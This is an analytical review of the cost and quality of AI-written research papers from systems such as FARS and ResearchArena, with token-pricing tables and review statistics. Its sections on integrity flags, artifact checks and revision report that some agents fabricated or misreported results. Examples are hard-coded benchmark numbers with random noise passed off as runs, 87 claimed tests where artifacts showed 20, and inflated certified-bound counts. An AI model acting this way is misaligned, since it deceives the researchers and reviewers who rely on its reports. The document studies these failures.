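|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 8.2% | 43.5% |
| 2 | 121 | 42.9% | 22.3% |
| 4 | 88 | 31.2% | 10.2% |
| 6 | 50 | 17.7% | 2.0% |
| 8 or 10 | 0 | 0% | – |

The mean overall rating was 3.17 and the median was 2. Reviewers also scored each paper from 1 to 4 on presentation (mean 2.46), soundness (2.15) and contribution (2.00). The overall rating correlated most strongly with contribution (0.74) and least with presentation (0.45), so better writing alone would probably not have earned many more papers a good rating.

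Reviewers criticized the experiments most often. Tang and colleagues used a language model to sort the reviewers' comments into categories and found complaints about the experiments in 93% of reviews, including all 50 that gave a score of 6. Reviewers often wanted more datasets or evidence that a result would hold in other settings. The short format explains some of this, but Tang and colleagues concede that a number of papers failed to support even their one central claim. More GPU time per paper might help, but only if the planning agent also designed a better test.

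*Science or Slop?* (Oh, Lee et al., 2026) matched 143 FARS papers, and 247 papers from a conference for AI-written research, with human papers on the same problems. It measured patterns such as how often one section refers to a table or figure in another, and a score combining them identified the AI paper in 85.9% of pairs. The human papers had all been accepted at leading venues, so the test compares FARS with good papers rather than the average submission. ICLR submissions with more of these patterns also tended to get lower ratings, though being recognisable as AI-written doesn't in itself make a paper bad.

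### Integrity problems

Reviewers flagged an integrity problem in 47 of the 282 reviews, affecting 39 of the 140 papers, or 28%. Analemma had asked them to reserve this flag for deception or for claims that the artifacts contradict. Twenty of the flagged reviews described methods or baselines that didn't exist or that differed from the code. Sixteen described results that reviewers judged fabricated or couldn't trace to any file, and 13 described false citations. A review could mention several problems. FARS automatically checks numbers and citations, but reviewers still found these problems.

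The true share of affected papers could be higher, because 45 of the 140 had only one reviewer, and a second might have flagged a problem the first missed. But the flags were concentrated in the papers with the lowest ratings. Only one of the 50 reviews that gave a 6 raised a flag.

These faults can be hard to see. In an example from outside the review, Lei Mao's *How Is FARS, The Fully Automated Research System?* (2026) examined a FARS paper called "Cap-and-Spill", which some people had promoted online as a breakthrough. The paper concerns models that split their work among many sub-networks, called experts, and must send each expert its share of the tokens. The baseline reserves room for 43 tokens per expert, although most of that space usually stays empty. The proposed method sends up to 16 tokens first and any overflow in a second pass.

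Mao couldn't see how this would save time. To be sure of losing nothing, the second pass needs room for the other 27 tokens, which brings the total back to 43. Mao then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 inspect the published code. Claude reported that the second pass had room for only 16 tokens, so the program would silently drop some of them. It attributed the whole speed-up to defects in the baseline, such as 17 pauses to synchronise the processor and GPU where the new method had four. Mao concluded that the paper was "fundamentally flawed". This is only one paper, and a language model analysed the code, but the argument about the 27 tokens requires only arithmetic.

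### The cost of an acceptable paper

Sixteen of the 140 reviewed papers had a mean rating of 6. At $1,120 per manuscript, each acceptable paper cost about $9,800. However, 14 of those 16 had only one reviewer. Only two of the 95 papers with two or three reviews had a mean of 6, so in that group the cost was about $53,000 per acceptable paper.

The gap is so large because no reviewer gave more than a 6. A paper can therefore average 6 only if every reviewer gives it a 6, which is much easier with one reviewer than with three. Reviewers agreed on the rating for only 28% of papers with more than one review.

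Chance could even account for the two papers that received only sixes. Reviewers gave a 6 in 36 of the 237 reviews of the 95 papers, or 15%. If they had given sixes at random at that rate, about 2.3% of papers with two reviews and 0.4% of papers with three would have received only sixes. That comes to between one and two of the 95 papers, close to the two observed.

The papers with one reviewer also did unusually well, with 14 of 45 (31%) receiving a 6. Reviewers chose which papers to review, so those who picked these may have been more generous or more interested in the topic, or the papers may have been better. There is no way to tell without second reviews, and the $9,800 figure depends mostly on these papers.

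The $53,000 figure is also very uncertain because it is based on only two papers. With two successes among 95 papers, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 0.26% to 7.4%, so the cost per success could be between $15,000 and $440,000. Requiring unanimity is also stricter than conference practice, since an area chair can accept a paper over one reviewer's objection. Tang and colleagues single out three papers that each received ratings of 6, 6 and 4. Their mean ratings are below 6, but two of the three reviewers would have accepted each paper. If the standard is a rating of at least 6 from most reviewers, at least five of the 95 papers meet it, and the cost per success is at most about $21,000.

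| Standard | Papers that meet it | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Finished manuscript | 166 of 166 | $1,120 |
| Mean human rating of at least 4 | 55 of 140 | $2,900 |
| At least 4 from every reviewer | 44 of 140 | $3,600 |
| Mean human rating of 6 | 16 of 140 | $9,800 |
| 6 from most reviewers, two or more reviews | at least 5 of 95 | at most $21,000 |
| Mean human rating of 6, two or more reviews | 2 of 95 | $53,000 |
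| At least 6 from an automated reviewer | 3 of 165 | $62,000 |

The last row uses scores from the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a language-model system that Tang and colleagues also ran on the papers. Its mean score was higher than the human reviewers' (5.00 per paper against 3.23), but it scored fewer papers at 6 or above because many of its scores fell just below that threshold. Pal and Mueller (2026), in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, found that about three quarters of the first 103 FARS papers had automated scores between 5 and 6. With so many papers near the threshold, slightly higher scores could reduce the $62,000 to a small fraction of that amount.

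None of these figures includes the reviewers' time. Assuming each review took three hours and a reviewer's time cost $50 an hour, the 282 reviews would have cost $42,300, or about $300 per paper reviewed. Including this cost would raise the $9,800 to about $12,400.

### Why Analemma published every paper

Tang and colleagues released all of these papers, most of which a laboratory would normally keep to itself, partly because evidence about earlier systems came mostly from selected papers or a few predefined tasks. It is hard to tell from such evidence what a system ordinarily produces. Because the full set includes the failures, outsiders can calculate a pass rate like those above, which they couldn't do from the AI Scientist team's three hand-picked workshop submissions.

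Tang and colleagues also object to the conference paper as the unit of research. They designed FARS to produce small, focused contributions, each a hypothesis and an attempt to test it. On this view, a clear negative result is a success, and $1,120 is the price of a tested hypothesis rather than a failed conference paper. GMT8 Press says in its notice of the launch that researchers often don't record failed results publicly, so others repeat the same work.

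*Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), one of the three papers rated 6, 6 and 4, is a good example of what they had in mind. It deals with language models that must find an answer among about 166 documents and tend to neglect those in the middle. An existing method moves the documents that receive the most attention to the end of the prompt, and repeats this five times. FARS's hypothesis was that one round would be enough if the attention scores were corrected for each document's position.

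The guess was wrong. On one model, 94.83% of answers were right with or without the correction. On the other, the correction raised the score from 47% to 56%, but five rounds without it reached 71%. FARS had tuned its method on the final test questions, which is usually a serious fault, but the negative result is more convincing because the method fell short even with that advantage. The result is still narrow, since FARS tried only one benchmark and two models, both variants of the 2023 model Llama 2.

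The other two papers are similarly limited. In *Output-Space Allocation Costs for Calibration-Guided LLM Compression* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), FARS changed how an existing method decides which parts of a model to compress most. The compressed model's average accuracy rose from 52.3% to 53.1%, but its perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, got 16% worse. *NLL-Guided Full-Attention Layer Selection for Training-Free Sliding-Window Adaptation* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has a more useful result. FARS found a way to choose which nine of a model's 36 layers should process a long prompt in full. The model then answered 64.6% of questions correctly, compared with 54.2% when the nine layers were evenly spaced. The test covered one model and one benchmark, and FARS took the 54.2% from an earlier paper instead of running the comparison itself. One reviewer flagged this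 paper for an integrity problem.

These three are also the only papers that Analemma submitted to the preprint server arXiv. Its staff first checked the facts, citations and artifacts and added a notice that FARS had done the research and most of the writing. The other 163 papers are on the company's own site, without that check. The case for publishing negative results depends on readers being able to rely on the tests. More than a quarter of the reviewed papers have integrity flags, so a reader would have to inspect the code before trusting any one of them.

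## Usage logs from researchers who worked with agents

Analemma published one total for FARS, without splitting it between GPUs and tokens. Logs from general-purpose coding agents are more detailed. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex record the tokens in each call, and several research groups have published these records from their own projects. Most of these projects were not end-to-end pipelines, because people chose the problem and directed the work.

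### A mathematics paper, task by task

Dupuy and colleagues itemised the AI work behind their paper, which answers a question from a 2014 workshop about repeatedly applied maps. The question was whether a property called post-critical finiteness passes from a map to its restrictions to smaller pieces of the space. Their main theorem also has a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

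Drafting and correcting the paper with Claude Opus 5.5 cost $15.92 at list prices. Readers can recompute that total from the researchers' token counts and rates.

| Kind of token | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | 282 | $4.00 | less than $0.01 |
| Cache writes | 553,711 | $8.00 | $4.43 |
| Cache reads | 44,406,202 | $0.20 | $8.88 |
| Output | 130,149 | $20.00 | $2.60 |
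| Total | 45,090,344 | | $15.92 |

The total is correct only at Anthropic's rate for a one-hour cache. With a five-minute cache, where writes cost $5.00 per million tokens, it would be $14.25. Without caching, the same tokens would cost $182 at the full input price.

The agent read 345 tokens for every token it wrote, because it reread its history at each turn. Its output alone came to nearly 100,000 words, far more than a paper of about 20 pages contains, so most of it must have been reasoning, commands and discarded text.

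The log lists ten tasks, but only four, including drafting, have a price. The other three priced tasks were working out and reviewing an example ($19.00), finding another example ($2.95 to $5.62), and revising after a coauthor's feedback ($2.08). Together, the four cost $40 to $43. The $19.00 falls between the totals at the two cache-writing rates ($16.73 and $19.40), probably because the main agent and its helper used different caches.

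The other six tasks have no price. For three of them, including most of the work in Lean, Dupuy and colleagues have token totals that add up to 10.1 million but lack either a breakdown by token type or a per-token rate. For the fourth, a review of the paper, the software didn't show a token count. Nobody recorded usage for the last two, which include the step that fixed the proof, so the log has a price for writing up the paper but not for finding its main idea. The original argument relied on a false equality. GPT-5.4 helped find a counterexample, and months later a Claude Fable 5 agent suggested a weaker statement that was enough to complete the proof.

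### Seven research papers translated into Lean

*Beyond the Library* has much fuller records for work in Lean. Its system runs a team of agents in Claude Code that translate a research paper's main theorems and their proofs into Lean. The project did this for seven existing papers, so its output is checked proofs rather than new manuscripts. The figures show how many tokens a research-scale task can use, but not what writing a paper costs.

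| Subject of the paper | Cached tokens read | Tokens written | List price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatorics | 0.60 billion | 3.4 million | $688 |
| Communication complexity | 1.85 billion | 9.2 million | $1,697 |
| Mechanism design | 1.35 billion | 5.3 million | $1,240 |
| Reconstructing damaged sequences | 2.76 billion | 11.3 million | $2,609 |
| Learning mixtures of distributions | 5.02 billion | 16.1 million | $4,527 |
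| Distances between points in the plane | 2.63 billion | 3.2 million | $2,481 |
| Cycles in graphs | 0.49 billion | 1.2 million | $438 |
| All seven | 14.70 billion | 49.7 million | $13,681 |

The token counts in these columns don't account for the whole $13,681. At the rates for Claude Opus 4.8, the main model, the cached reads cost $7,350 and the output $1,243. Another 11 million tokens of uncached input cost $55. The remaining $5,000 or so, more than a third of the total, must be mostly cache writes, since the project priced them but left them out of its table.

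Errors in the log can be even larger. For the paper on cycles in graphs, Claude Code stored 8,514 records of 3,804 messages, so pricing every record would have put the cost at $1,141 instead of $438.

The researchers actually paid about $1,200, for six months of a $200 subscription. Neither figure includes the time of the experts who compared the formal statements with the papers. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what the paper's authors intended. The work on the combinatorics paper also found a lemma that was false as published. The theorem may still be true, but its published proof has a gap, and the Lean version has to assume the step that depended on the lemma.

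### Logs from larger projects

A particle-physics project comes closer to giving a price for both the research and the paper. *Analytic next-to-leading-order helicity cross sections* (Camarda, Cieri and colleagues, 2026) derives formulas for how proton collisions produce W and Z bosons. Claude agents did the algebra, wrote the code and ran the checks over several hundred sessions, while the physicists set the goals and reviewed the results. The formulas match the results of an existing numerical program to within a few parts in 10,000 and run more than 100,000 times faster.

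The project used 23.5 billion tokens, of which the agents wrote 35.6 million. All of this would have cost $18,023 at list price, but the physicists used a subscription. Cached reads made up 97% of the tokens, and without the cache discount the list-price cost would have been about $100,000. The $18,023 is more than 1,000 times the cost of drafting the mathematics paper, mainly because the agents also did most of the calculation and programming.

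The same pattern appears in software development. For *WFDB-x* (2026), agents rewrote a package for medical signals, such as heart recordings, in seven programming languages. In two weeks, they made 18,655 model calls that read an average of 254,000 tokens each. At list prices, the calls cost about $1,740, made up of $920 for cache reads, $620 for cache writes and $200 for output. The agents read almost 500 times as many tokens as they wrote, but the input cost only about eight times as much as the output.

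Cache writes can also be the largest expense. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026) reports that a single brain-imaging analysis with Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about $140. Writing 19.9 million tokens to the cache cost $75, reading 180.2 million from it cost $54, and output cost $13. The paper attributes the cost mainly to cache writes and output, but in its figures cache reads cost about four times as much as output.

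*Stratonovich Waves Driven by Space-Time Gaussian Noise* (Chen, 2026) presents a book-length proof developed with models from four families. Agents processed 22.62 billion input tokens through Codex and read another 11.28 billion cached tokens through Claude Code, but Chen didn't record the subscription costs. Models from different families reviewed one another's proofs. Lean checked parts of the book, but not two of its four main theorems, and no human has yet read the technical chapters in full.

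### Drafts from swarms of agents

Reviewing the output is an even bigger problem when agents also choose what to work on. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave large groups of agents a topic or a whole field, access to the literature and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. By late September, the agents had produced material for 45 potential papers on optimisation and physical science, including 22 complete drafts, and had proposed eight programmes of laboratory experiments.

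Gusev and Bernal Neira paid $800 a month for four subscriptions. They didn't meter the runs, but a program that prices session logs at list rates estimated that the first four weeks of usage would have cost more than $15,000. That is at least $330 per potential paper, or $680 if only complete drafts count. By their rough estimate, writing up a set of results took more tokens than obtaining them. They attribute this partly to their own instructions, which called for five new agents to review each stage of a paper and for the cycle to repeat until no major problem remained.

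They estimate that checking each of the 53 papers and programmes would take three working days, or about 160 days in total. At $50 an hour and eight hours a day, that would cost about $64,000, more than four times the list price of the tokens and 80 times the monthly subscription bill. Three days may well be too little for a long mathematical draft.

Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they checked. But a first draft wasn't enough. The agents initially reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 test problems, then lowered the number to 203 in the final draft after another agent's audit found that their checking program had accepted invalid steps. Most of the material is unreviewed, so the project has no pass rate from which to calculate a cost per acceptable paper.

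### Particle-physics analyses and human time

In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) asked for much more specific results. Given a short prompt and archived data from a particle collider, their system planned the analysis, wrote the code, estimated the uncertainties and drafted a detailed report. Other agents reviewed each stage. A physicist had to approve the work before the system could examine the full data in the region where a signal might appear.

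Each analysis took about 10 hours on a $200-a-month Claude subscription, including waits for the subscription's usage limits to reset. Moreno and colleagues separate out these waits and the time for human review after the approval step. Their review time doesn't include any checking done after work on a short paper begins.

The 10 hours produced a credible draft rather than a finished measurement. Eight of the nine numbers the team compared with published values were within two standard deviations, though two of those agreed partly because the uncertainties were wide. The ninth was 3.4 standard deviations too low. The agents were good at finding problems in their own analyses but didn't always fix them. Moreno and colleagues examined only two of the analyses closely and say human experts should independently reproduce every result.

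In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz (2026) describes closely supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in theoretical physics. The paper took two weeks, more than 110 drafts and 36 million tokens. According to *The Vibe Physics Human Moat*, a blog post about the project, Schwartz spent an estimated 50 to 60 hours on it, and the tokens were about 27.5 million of input and 8.6 million of output.

Those tokens would cost about $350 without a cache discount at Anthropic's prices for the next version, Opus 4.6, which were $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Schwartz's time would cost $2,500 to $3,000 at $50 an hour, or seven to nine times as much. The token count is probably incomplete, because it has only three input tokens for each output token, while the logs above have hundreds. It may leave out most of the tokens that the model re-read.

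### List price, subscription price and computing cost

The dollar figures in these projects measure different things. List price is what a customer pays per token to use a model through the provider's programming interface. A subscription is a flat fee for access up to a usage limit. Computing cost is what the provider spends on chips, electricity and data centres to run the model, and providers rarely disclose it.

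Subscriptions gave heavy users a large discount, but its size varied. The seven papers in *Beyond the Library* would have cost 11 times as much at list price as the researchers paid. For a separate test on 32 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition, the ratio was about six ($939 against $150). In the swarm project it was at least 19, partly because one provider repeatedly reset the usage limits early. A light user might get no discount. The four priced tasks in the log by Dupuy and colleagues would have cost about $40 in total at list price, much less than a $200 monthly subscription.

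It is also hard to assign part of a subscription to one project. *From Experiments to Decisions* (2026) used four subscriptions, which cost $800 for the month, on a project that lasted about two weeks. Prorating the fee gives $373, but the paper calls this an accounting convention rather than a measured expense. The $800 was due in full, and a project can use up most of a month's allowance in a few days. The same method would give an absurd $2.78 for 10 hours' work on the particle-physics analyses.

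Dividing a subscription's price by time makes more sense if the agent runs constantly. *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks* (Urban, 2026) puts the cost of translating much of a topology textbook into a formal language at about $100, half the price of one month on a $200 plan. A script repeated the prompt whenever the agent stopped, and the agent used up each weekly allowance before the week ended. But anyone repeating only those two weeks of work would still have to pay for the whole month.

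A researcher with a subscription can run more analyses at no extra cost until reaching the usage limit, and then has to wait, buy another plan or pay by the token. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that their agents spent most of the project waiting for limits to reset. They also note that some users have to pay list price because of privacy needs or their institution's rules, so the $800 figure doesn't apply to them.

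Neither price is a reliable measure of the provider's computing cost. A list price can include a profit and help pay for developing the model, while a subscription can cost a heavy user less than the provider spends on that user. For example, in September 2026, about ten thousand OpenAI agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while producing a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down when a smooth external force drives the fluid. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an outside estimate that a customer would have paid between several million and about ten million dollars for the run, while OpenAI's own computing cost was near one million. OpenAI hasn't confirmed either number, so the gap between them is uncertain.

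Electricity is probably a small part of computing cost. *WFDB-x* uses energy estimates of 39 watt-hours per million cached tokens read and 1,950 per million output tokens. At those rates, the project's cache reads and output would have used about 200 kilowatt-hours, or $30 of electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. But the estimates rely on the ratios between Anthropic's prices, so they can't be used to check independently whether those prices reflect costs.

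### The same number of tokens at different prices

Token counts are more stable than any of these prices, but the total alone isn't enough to calculate a cost. The table below prices two versions of a paper that uses 130 million tokens, about the average for FARS. Both versions have one million tokens of output and differ only in the share of input that comes from the cache.

| | Mostly cached | Mostly uncached |
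|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 125 million | 25 million |
| Uncached input | 4 million | 104 million |
| Output | 1 million | 1 million |
| Total tokens | 130 million | 130 million |
| List price with Claude Opus 5.5 | $61 | $441 |
| List price with GPT-6.2 Astra | $122 | $882 |

The first version with Opus 5.5 costs 125 × $0.20 + 4 × $4.00 + 1 × $20.00 = $61. Changing only the cached share makes the cost more than seven times as high, and changing the model as well makes it more than 14 times as high. The example leaves out the extra charge for writing to the cache, which would raise the $61 to $77 if the four million new tokens went into an hour-long cache.

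Published logs cover an even wider range of prices per token. *AI CFD Scientist* (2026), a system that studies fluid flow through many short calls and doesn't use a cache, is at the expensive end. One of its experiments used 1.7 million input tokens and 1.0 million output tokens and cost $11.87. At the same rates, reading 209 million cached tokens, as a rival system did, would cost about $26, which is little more than twice as much for 77 times as many tokens.

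| Project | Total tokens | Share read from cache | List price | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting task, Dupuy and colleagues | 45 million | 98% | $15.92 | $0.35 |
| *WFDB-x* | 4.7 billion | 97% | $1,740 | $0.37 |
| *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* | 201 million | 90% | $140 | $0.70 |
| Camarda and colleagues | 23.5 billion | 97% | $18,023 | $0.77 |
| One experiment, *AI CFD Scientist* | 2.7 million | 0% | $11.87 | $4.38 |

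A paper with 130 million tokens would cost between $46 and $100 at the prices per million in the first four rows. It would cost about $570 at the price in the last row, although few systems would use that many tokens without a cache. The rows also involve different models, so caching doesn't explain all of the variation.

Even a small mistake in the cached rate can matter. Bai and colleagues list GPT-5's cached input at a tenth of the full price but use a fifth in their cost formula, which may be only a misprint. At GPT-5's prices, the higher rate would raise the cost of the mostly cached paper from $31 to $46.

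*BIABench* (2026), a test of agents that analyse biological images, avoids much of this uncertainty. It always reports token counts alongside costs and states whether each cost comes from a provider's bill or from list prices. It lists tokens for uncached input, cache writes, cache reads and output separately, so readers can recalculate the cost of a run when rates change.

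## Controlled tests of whether more spending gives better papers

The costs so far range from 31 cents to more than $1,000 per paper, but they come from systems with different models, topics and standards, so comparing them doesn't show whether spending more produces a better paper. Several groups have tested this more directly, either by giving different agents the same task or by changing how much computing, revision or checking goes into a paper.

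### 117 papers from three agents

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three coding agents, each running on its own developer's model: Claude Code with Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code with K2.5. The study's deliberately simple scaffold, ResearchArena, gives the agent a topic and a short guideline for each stage. The agent then finds an idea, plans and runs the experiments, and writes a paper. At each stage, it also scores its own work and revises it up to three times if the score is too low.

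Each agent made three attempts at each of 13 computer-science topics, for a total of 117 papers. Five topics, such as compiler optimisation, needed only ordinary processors. For the other eight, such as computer vision, the agent had one Nvidia RTX A6000 GPU. The papers cost about $1,000 in total, or $8.55 each.

The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, the automated system that also scored the FARS papers, read the manuscripts without the code or results. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues gave it 102 FARS papers and 200 human submissions to ICLR 2025, half accepted and half rejected. The reviewer gives scores but no decisions, so the researchers read every review and judged whether it recommended acceptance.

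| Papers | Number | Mean score (out of 10) | Recommended for acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025, accepted | 100 | 5.59 | 76% |
| ICLR 2025, rejected | 100 | 5.34 | 52% |
| Claude Code | 39 | 5.45 | 41% |
| FARS | 102 | 5.06 | 22% |
| Codex | 39 | 4.93 | 13% |
| Kimi Code | 39 | 4.24 | 5% |

Claude Code's papers have a mean score similar to that of ordinary ICLR submissions. The reviewer recommended 23 of the 117 agent papers, at a cost of $43 per recommended paper.

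For human papers, the reviewer's recommendations only weakly predict ICLR's decisions. The reviewer recommended more than half of the papers that ICLR had rejected. Given ICLR's overall acceptance rate of 32%, the conference would have accepted only about 41% of the submissions this reviewer recommends. The reviewer's mean scores for accepted and rejected papers differ by only 0.25 points, compared with 1.52 points for ICLR's own reviewers. Some of that gap is unavoidable, because ICLR based its decisions on its own reviewers' scores.

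### What the artifacts showed

All three agents then reviewed all 117 papers, this time with access to the code, logs and result files. Two of the researchers also inspected each paper and its artifacts together, looking for fabricated results, underpowered experiments and plans that the agent didn't carry out. An experiment counted as underpowered if, for example, it used a single small dataset where the claim needed several.

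| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score, manuscript only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Mean score, with artifacts | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers whose results or methods don't match the artifacts | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with false references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Papers that depart from the experimental plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |
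| Experiments planned per paper | 10.6 | 5.7 | 13.2 |
| Hours per paper | 13.0 | 6.8 | 4.1 |

"False references" covers real papers cited with wrong details as well as papers that don't exist, so those percentages overstate outright invention.

Every agent scored lower once reviewers could see the artifacts, and Claude Code lost most of its lead over Codex. The remaining 0.09-point lead means little, because Claude Code and Codex each scored its own papers higher than the other agents' papers. The reviewing agents also differed widely in severity, with Codex giving the same 117 papers an average score of 2.9 and Kimi Code 5.7.

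Codex fabricated the least, partly because it planned the fewest experiments, about half as many as Claude Code, and often described its papers as pilot studies. One of them tested a single image model on one small, standard set of pictures, too little to support a general conclusion. Kimi Code planned the most experiments and spent the least time on them. For one paper on adapting image models, it hard-coded the desired benchmark results and generated the "runs" by adding random variation to them.

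Claude Code's faults were harder to spot. One of its papers reported tests on 87 programs, but the artifacts covered only 20. Nothing in the manuscript revealed the gap, so the Stanford reviewer gave the paper 5.6, about the average for an accepted ICLR paper. Another Claude Code paper closely resembled an existing study but didn't cite it or include a comparison with it. Access to the code wouldn't reveal that fault either.

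Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a leading venue. Only one paper averaged 6 from the reviewers who saw the artifacts, and their guidelines defined 6 as marginal and 8 as acceptable. The Stanford reviewer gave that paper 5.8.

### Is ResearchArena 100 times cheaper than FARS?

Zhang and colleagues say their papers are roughly 100 times cheaper than those from FARS. They compare about $9 per paper with about $1,040, an early figure for FARS that later rose to $1,120. The arithmetic is right, but the two figures may not cover the same costs.

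The FARS total includes GPUs. Zhang and colleagues don't say whether their $1,000 does, but the running times allow a rough estimate. Each agent wrote 24 papers on GPU topics. If these took the average time and the agent kept the GPU throughout, the total is

24 × (13.0 + 6.8 + 4.1) = about 574 GPU-hours.

At $2.00 an hour, that would cost $1,147 and raise the price of a paper from $8.55 to about $18. The real cost is probably lower, since the A6000 is older and slower than the H100. Even at about $18 a paper, ResearchArena would be about 60 times cheaper than FARS.

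Subscriptions could make a larger difference. The researchers don't say whether they paid for the agents by the token or through monthly plans. In the projects with usage logs, list prices were between 6 and at least 19 times what subscribers paid. If the $1,000 paid for subscriptions with similar discounts, the list price would be $51 to $162 per paper. With GPU time added, FARS would then cost between 7 and 18 times as much as ResearchArena. A pay-per-token bill of $9 per paper is also plausible, because agents use few tokens while they wait for experiments.

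Most of the saving probably comes from running smaller experiments. A ResearchArena paper on a GPU topic used about eight GPU-hours, while FARS had about 400 available per paper. GPUs probably account for $700 to $1,000 of the $1,120 FARS spent per paper. That leaves $120 to $420 for tokens, or 14 to 49 times ResearchArena's $8.55.

The claim that the cheaper papers are at least as good depends on the Stanford reviewer, which scored Claude Code's papers 0.39 points higher than FARS's. FARS deliberately wrote short papers, which may score lower when judged as conference papers. Nobody has put the two sets through the same review with access to the artifacts. Claude Code's papers may also have cost more than the $8.55 average, since they took the longest.

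### What no successes in 117 papers implies

With no acceptable papers, it isn't possible to calculate a cost per acceptable paper, but there is a simple way to set a lower limit. If each paper has the same chance *p* of being acceptable, the chance that all 117 fail is (1 − *p*)^117. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 2.5%. The "rule of three" is a shortcut for the same calculation: after *n* attempts without a success, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3/*n*. Here that is 3/117, or 2.6%, and the cost per acceptable paper is at least

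$8.55 ÷ 0.026 = about $330.

The number of papers cancels out, so the limit is always a third of total spending, and any error in the $1,000 total changes the limit proportionally. Adding $1,147 for GPUs raises the limit to about $720. At list prices, which are 19 times the subscription bill, the limit would exceed $6,000 even without GPUs.

The calculation also treats the 117 papers as equal and independent attempts. They aren't, because each of three agents tried every topic three times, and one agent fabricated results in most of its papers. For Claude Code alone, no successes in 39 papers rules out only pass rates above about 7.7%. If it accounted for a third of the spending, its lower limit would be about $110.

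The researchers who applied this standard also knew that agents had written the papers. A conference might have accepted one or two, especially if its reviewers didn't look at the code.

Checking affects the cost more than any of these corrections, except perhaps a large subscription discount. If two people each spent an hour on every paper at $50 an hour, checking would cost $11,700 and raise the minimum from $330 to about $4,200. FARS spent $9,800 to $53,000 for each paper with a mean human rating of 6. ResearchArena isn't necessarily cheaper by this measure, because its true cost could be many times higher than the $330 minimum.

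### More computing

To test whether better hardware would improve the papers, Zhang and colleagues had Codex repeat the eight GPU topics on H100s, again with three attempts each. Their paper lists one H100 in one place and eight in another, but even one is much faster than the A6000. The mean score from reviewers who were given the artifacts fell from 4.50 to 4.26. Scores rose slightly on three topics, stayed the same on one and fell on four. The largest drop was one point, on datasets and benchmarks. The researchers conclude that the agent's experimental design was the bottleneck.

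This test used only Codex, the agent that planned the fewest experiments. An agent that plans a small study gains little from a faster machine. Claude Code planned nearly twice as many experiments and might have benefited more.

Paying for GPUs may have another drawback. In the original runs, Codex's papers on GPU topics scored 0.61 points higher than its other papers when the reviewer saw only the manuscript, but 0.03 points lower when reviewers also saw the artifacts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents can easily write a polished paper in a well-known field such as computer vision, while GPU experiments are harder to run correctly. The topics also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hardware.

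Yamada and colleagues found that more computing helped the template-free AI Scientist. They varied the number of nodes in its search, where each node is one version of the experiment, and the scores from their automated reviewer rose with larger searches. Scores were also higher when the underlying model was newer, a correlation very unlikely to be due to chance. With recent models, the average paper approached the borderline for acceptance at a workshop.

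The two results are compatible because Codex could ignore the faster hardware, while a larger search forces the AI Scientist to try more versions and keep the promising ones. A few extra attempts can produce working code for a paper that would otherwise have failed. But the AI Scientist's gain was measured by a reviewer that its own team built and that reads only the manuscript. The ResearchArena results show that such scores can rise even when the experiments don't improve. Yamada and colleagues also plot scores against search size without giving a price for each step, so their results can't show how much an extra point costs.

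ResearchArena provides some evidence that newer models help. With the same scaffold, the choice of agent changed the score by more than a point when artifacts were included. Time spent predicts the score less well. Claude Code took almost twice as long per paper as Codex and scored 0.52 points higher on the manuscript alone, but only 0.09 points higher with artifacts.

### More rounds of revision

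Another way to spend more is to keep revising the same paper. *AppliedScientist* tested this on 30 human-written ICLR submissions, 25 rejected and five accepted as borderline cases. In each of five rounds, an agent read a review, edited the code, ran new experiments and rewrote the manuscript. An automated reviewer then read the new version without seeing earlier drafts or scores. The five rounds cost about $65 per paper, including nine hours on one GPU.

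The system's own reviewer gave the original papers an average score of 5.37 and the best revision of each an average of 6.53, a gain of 1.16 points. The average from the Stanford reviewer, whose comments the agent never received, rose by only 0.65, from 5.50 to 6.15. By the Stanford scores, the number of papers at 6 or above rose from 3 to 19. The 30 revisions cost about $1,950, or roughly $120 for each additional paper that reached 6.

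Using the best of five revisions exaggerates the effect, because a noisy reviewer will sometimes give a high score by luck. *AppliedScientist* lists every score from its own reviewer for ten randomly chosen papers. The originals averaged 5.3, the best revisions 6.6, and the final (fifth) revisions only 5.8, so more than half of the apparent gain for these papers came from picking the best round. After the first two rounds, the average was slightly below that of the originals.

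The 0.65-point gain in the Stanford reviewer's scores is also suspiciously large. It is more than twice the 0.25-point gap that Zhang and colleagues found between accepted and rejected ICLR papers. Either revision makes a rejected paper much better than the typical accepted one, or the agent is improving features that raise this reviewer's scores more than they would raise a person's.

A comparison group provides better evidence that feedback matters. In this group, the agent received no outside review, only the same instruction in every round to criticise and improve its own paper, and scores rose much less. But the reviewer that guided the other papers also did the scoring, so some of their advantage could come from the agent learning what that reviewer scores highly. The Stanford reviewer didn't score the comparison group.

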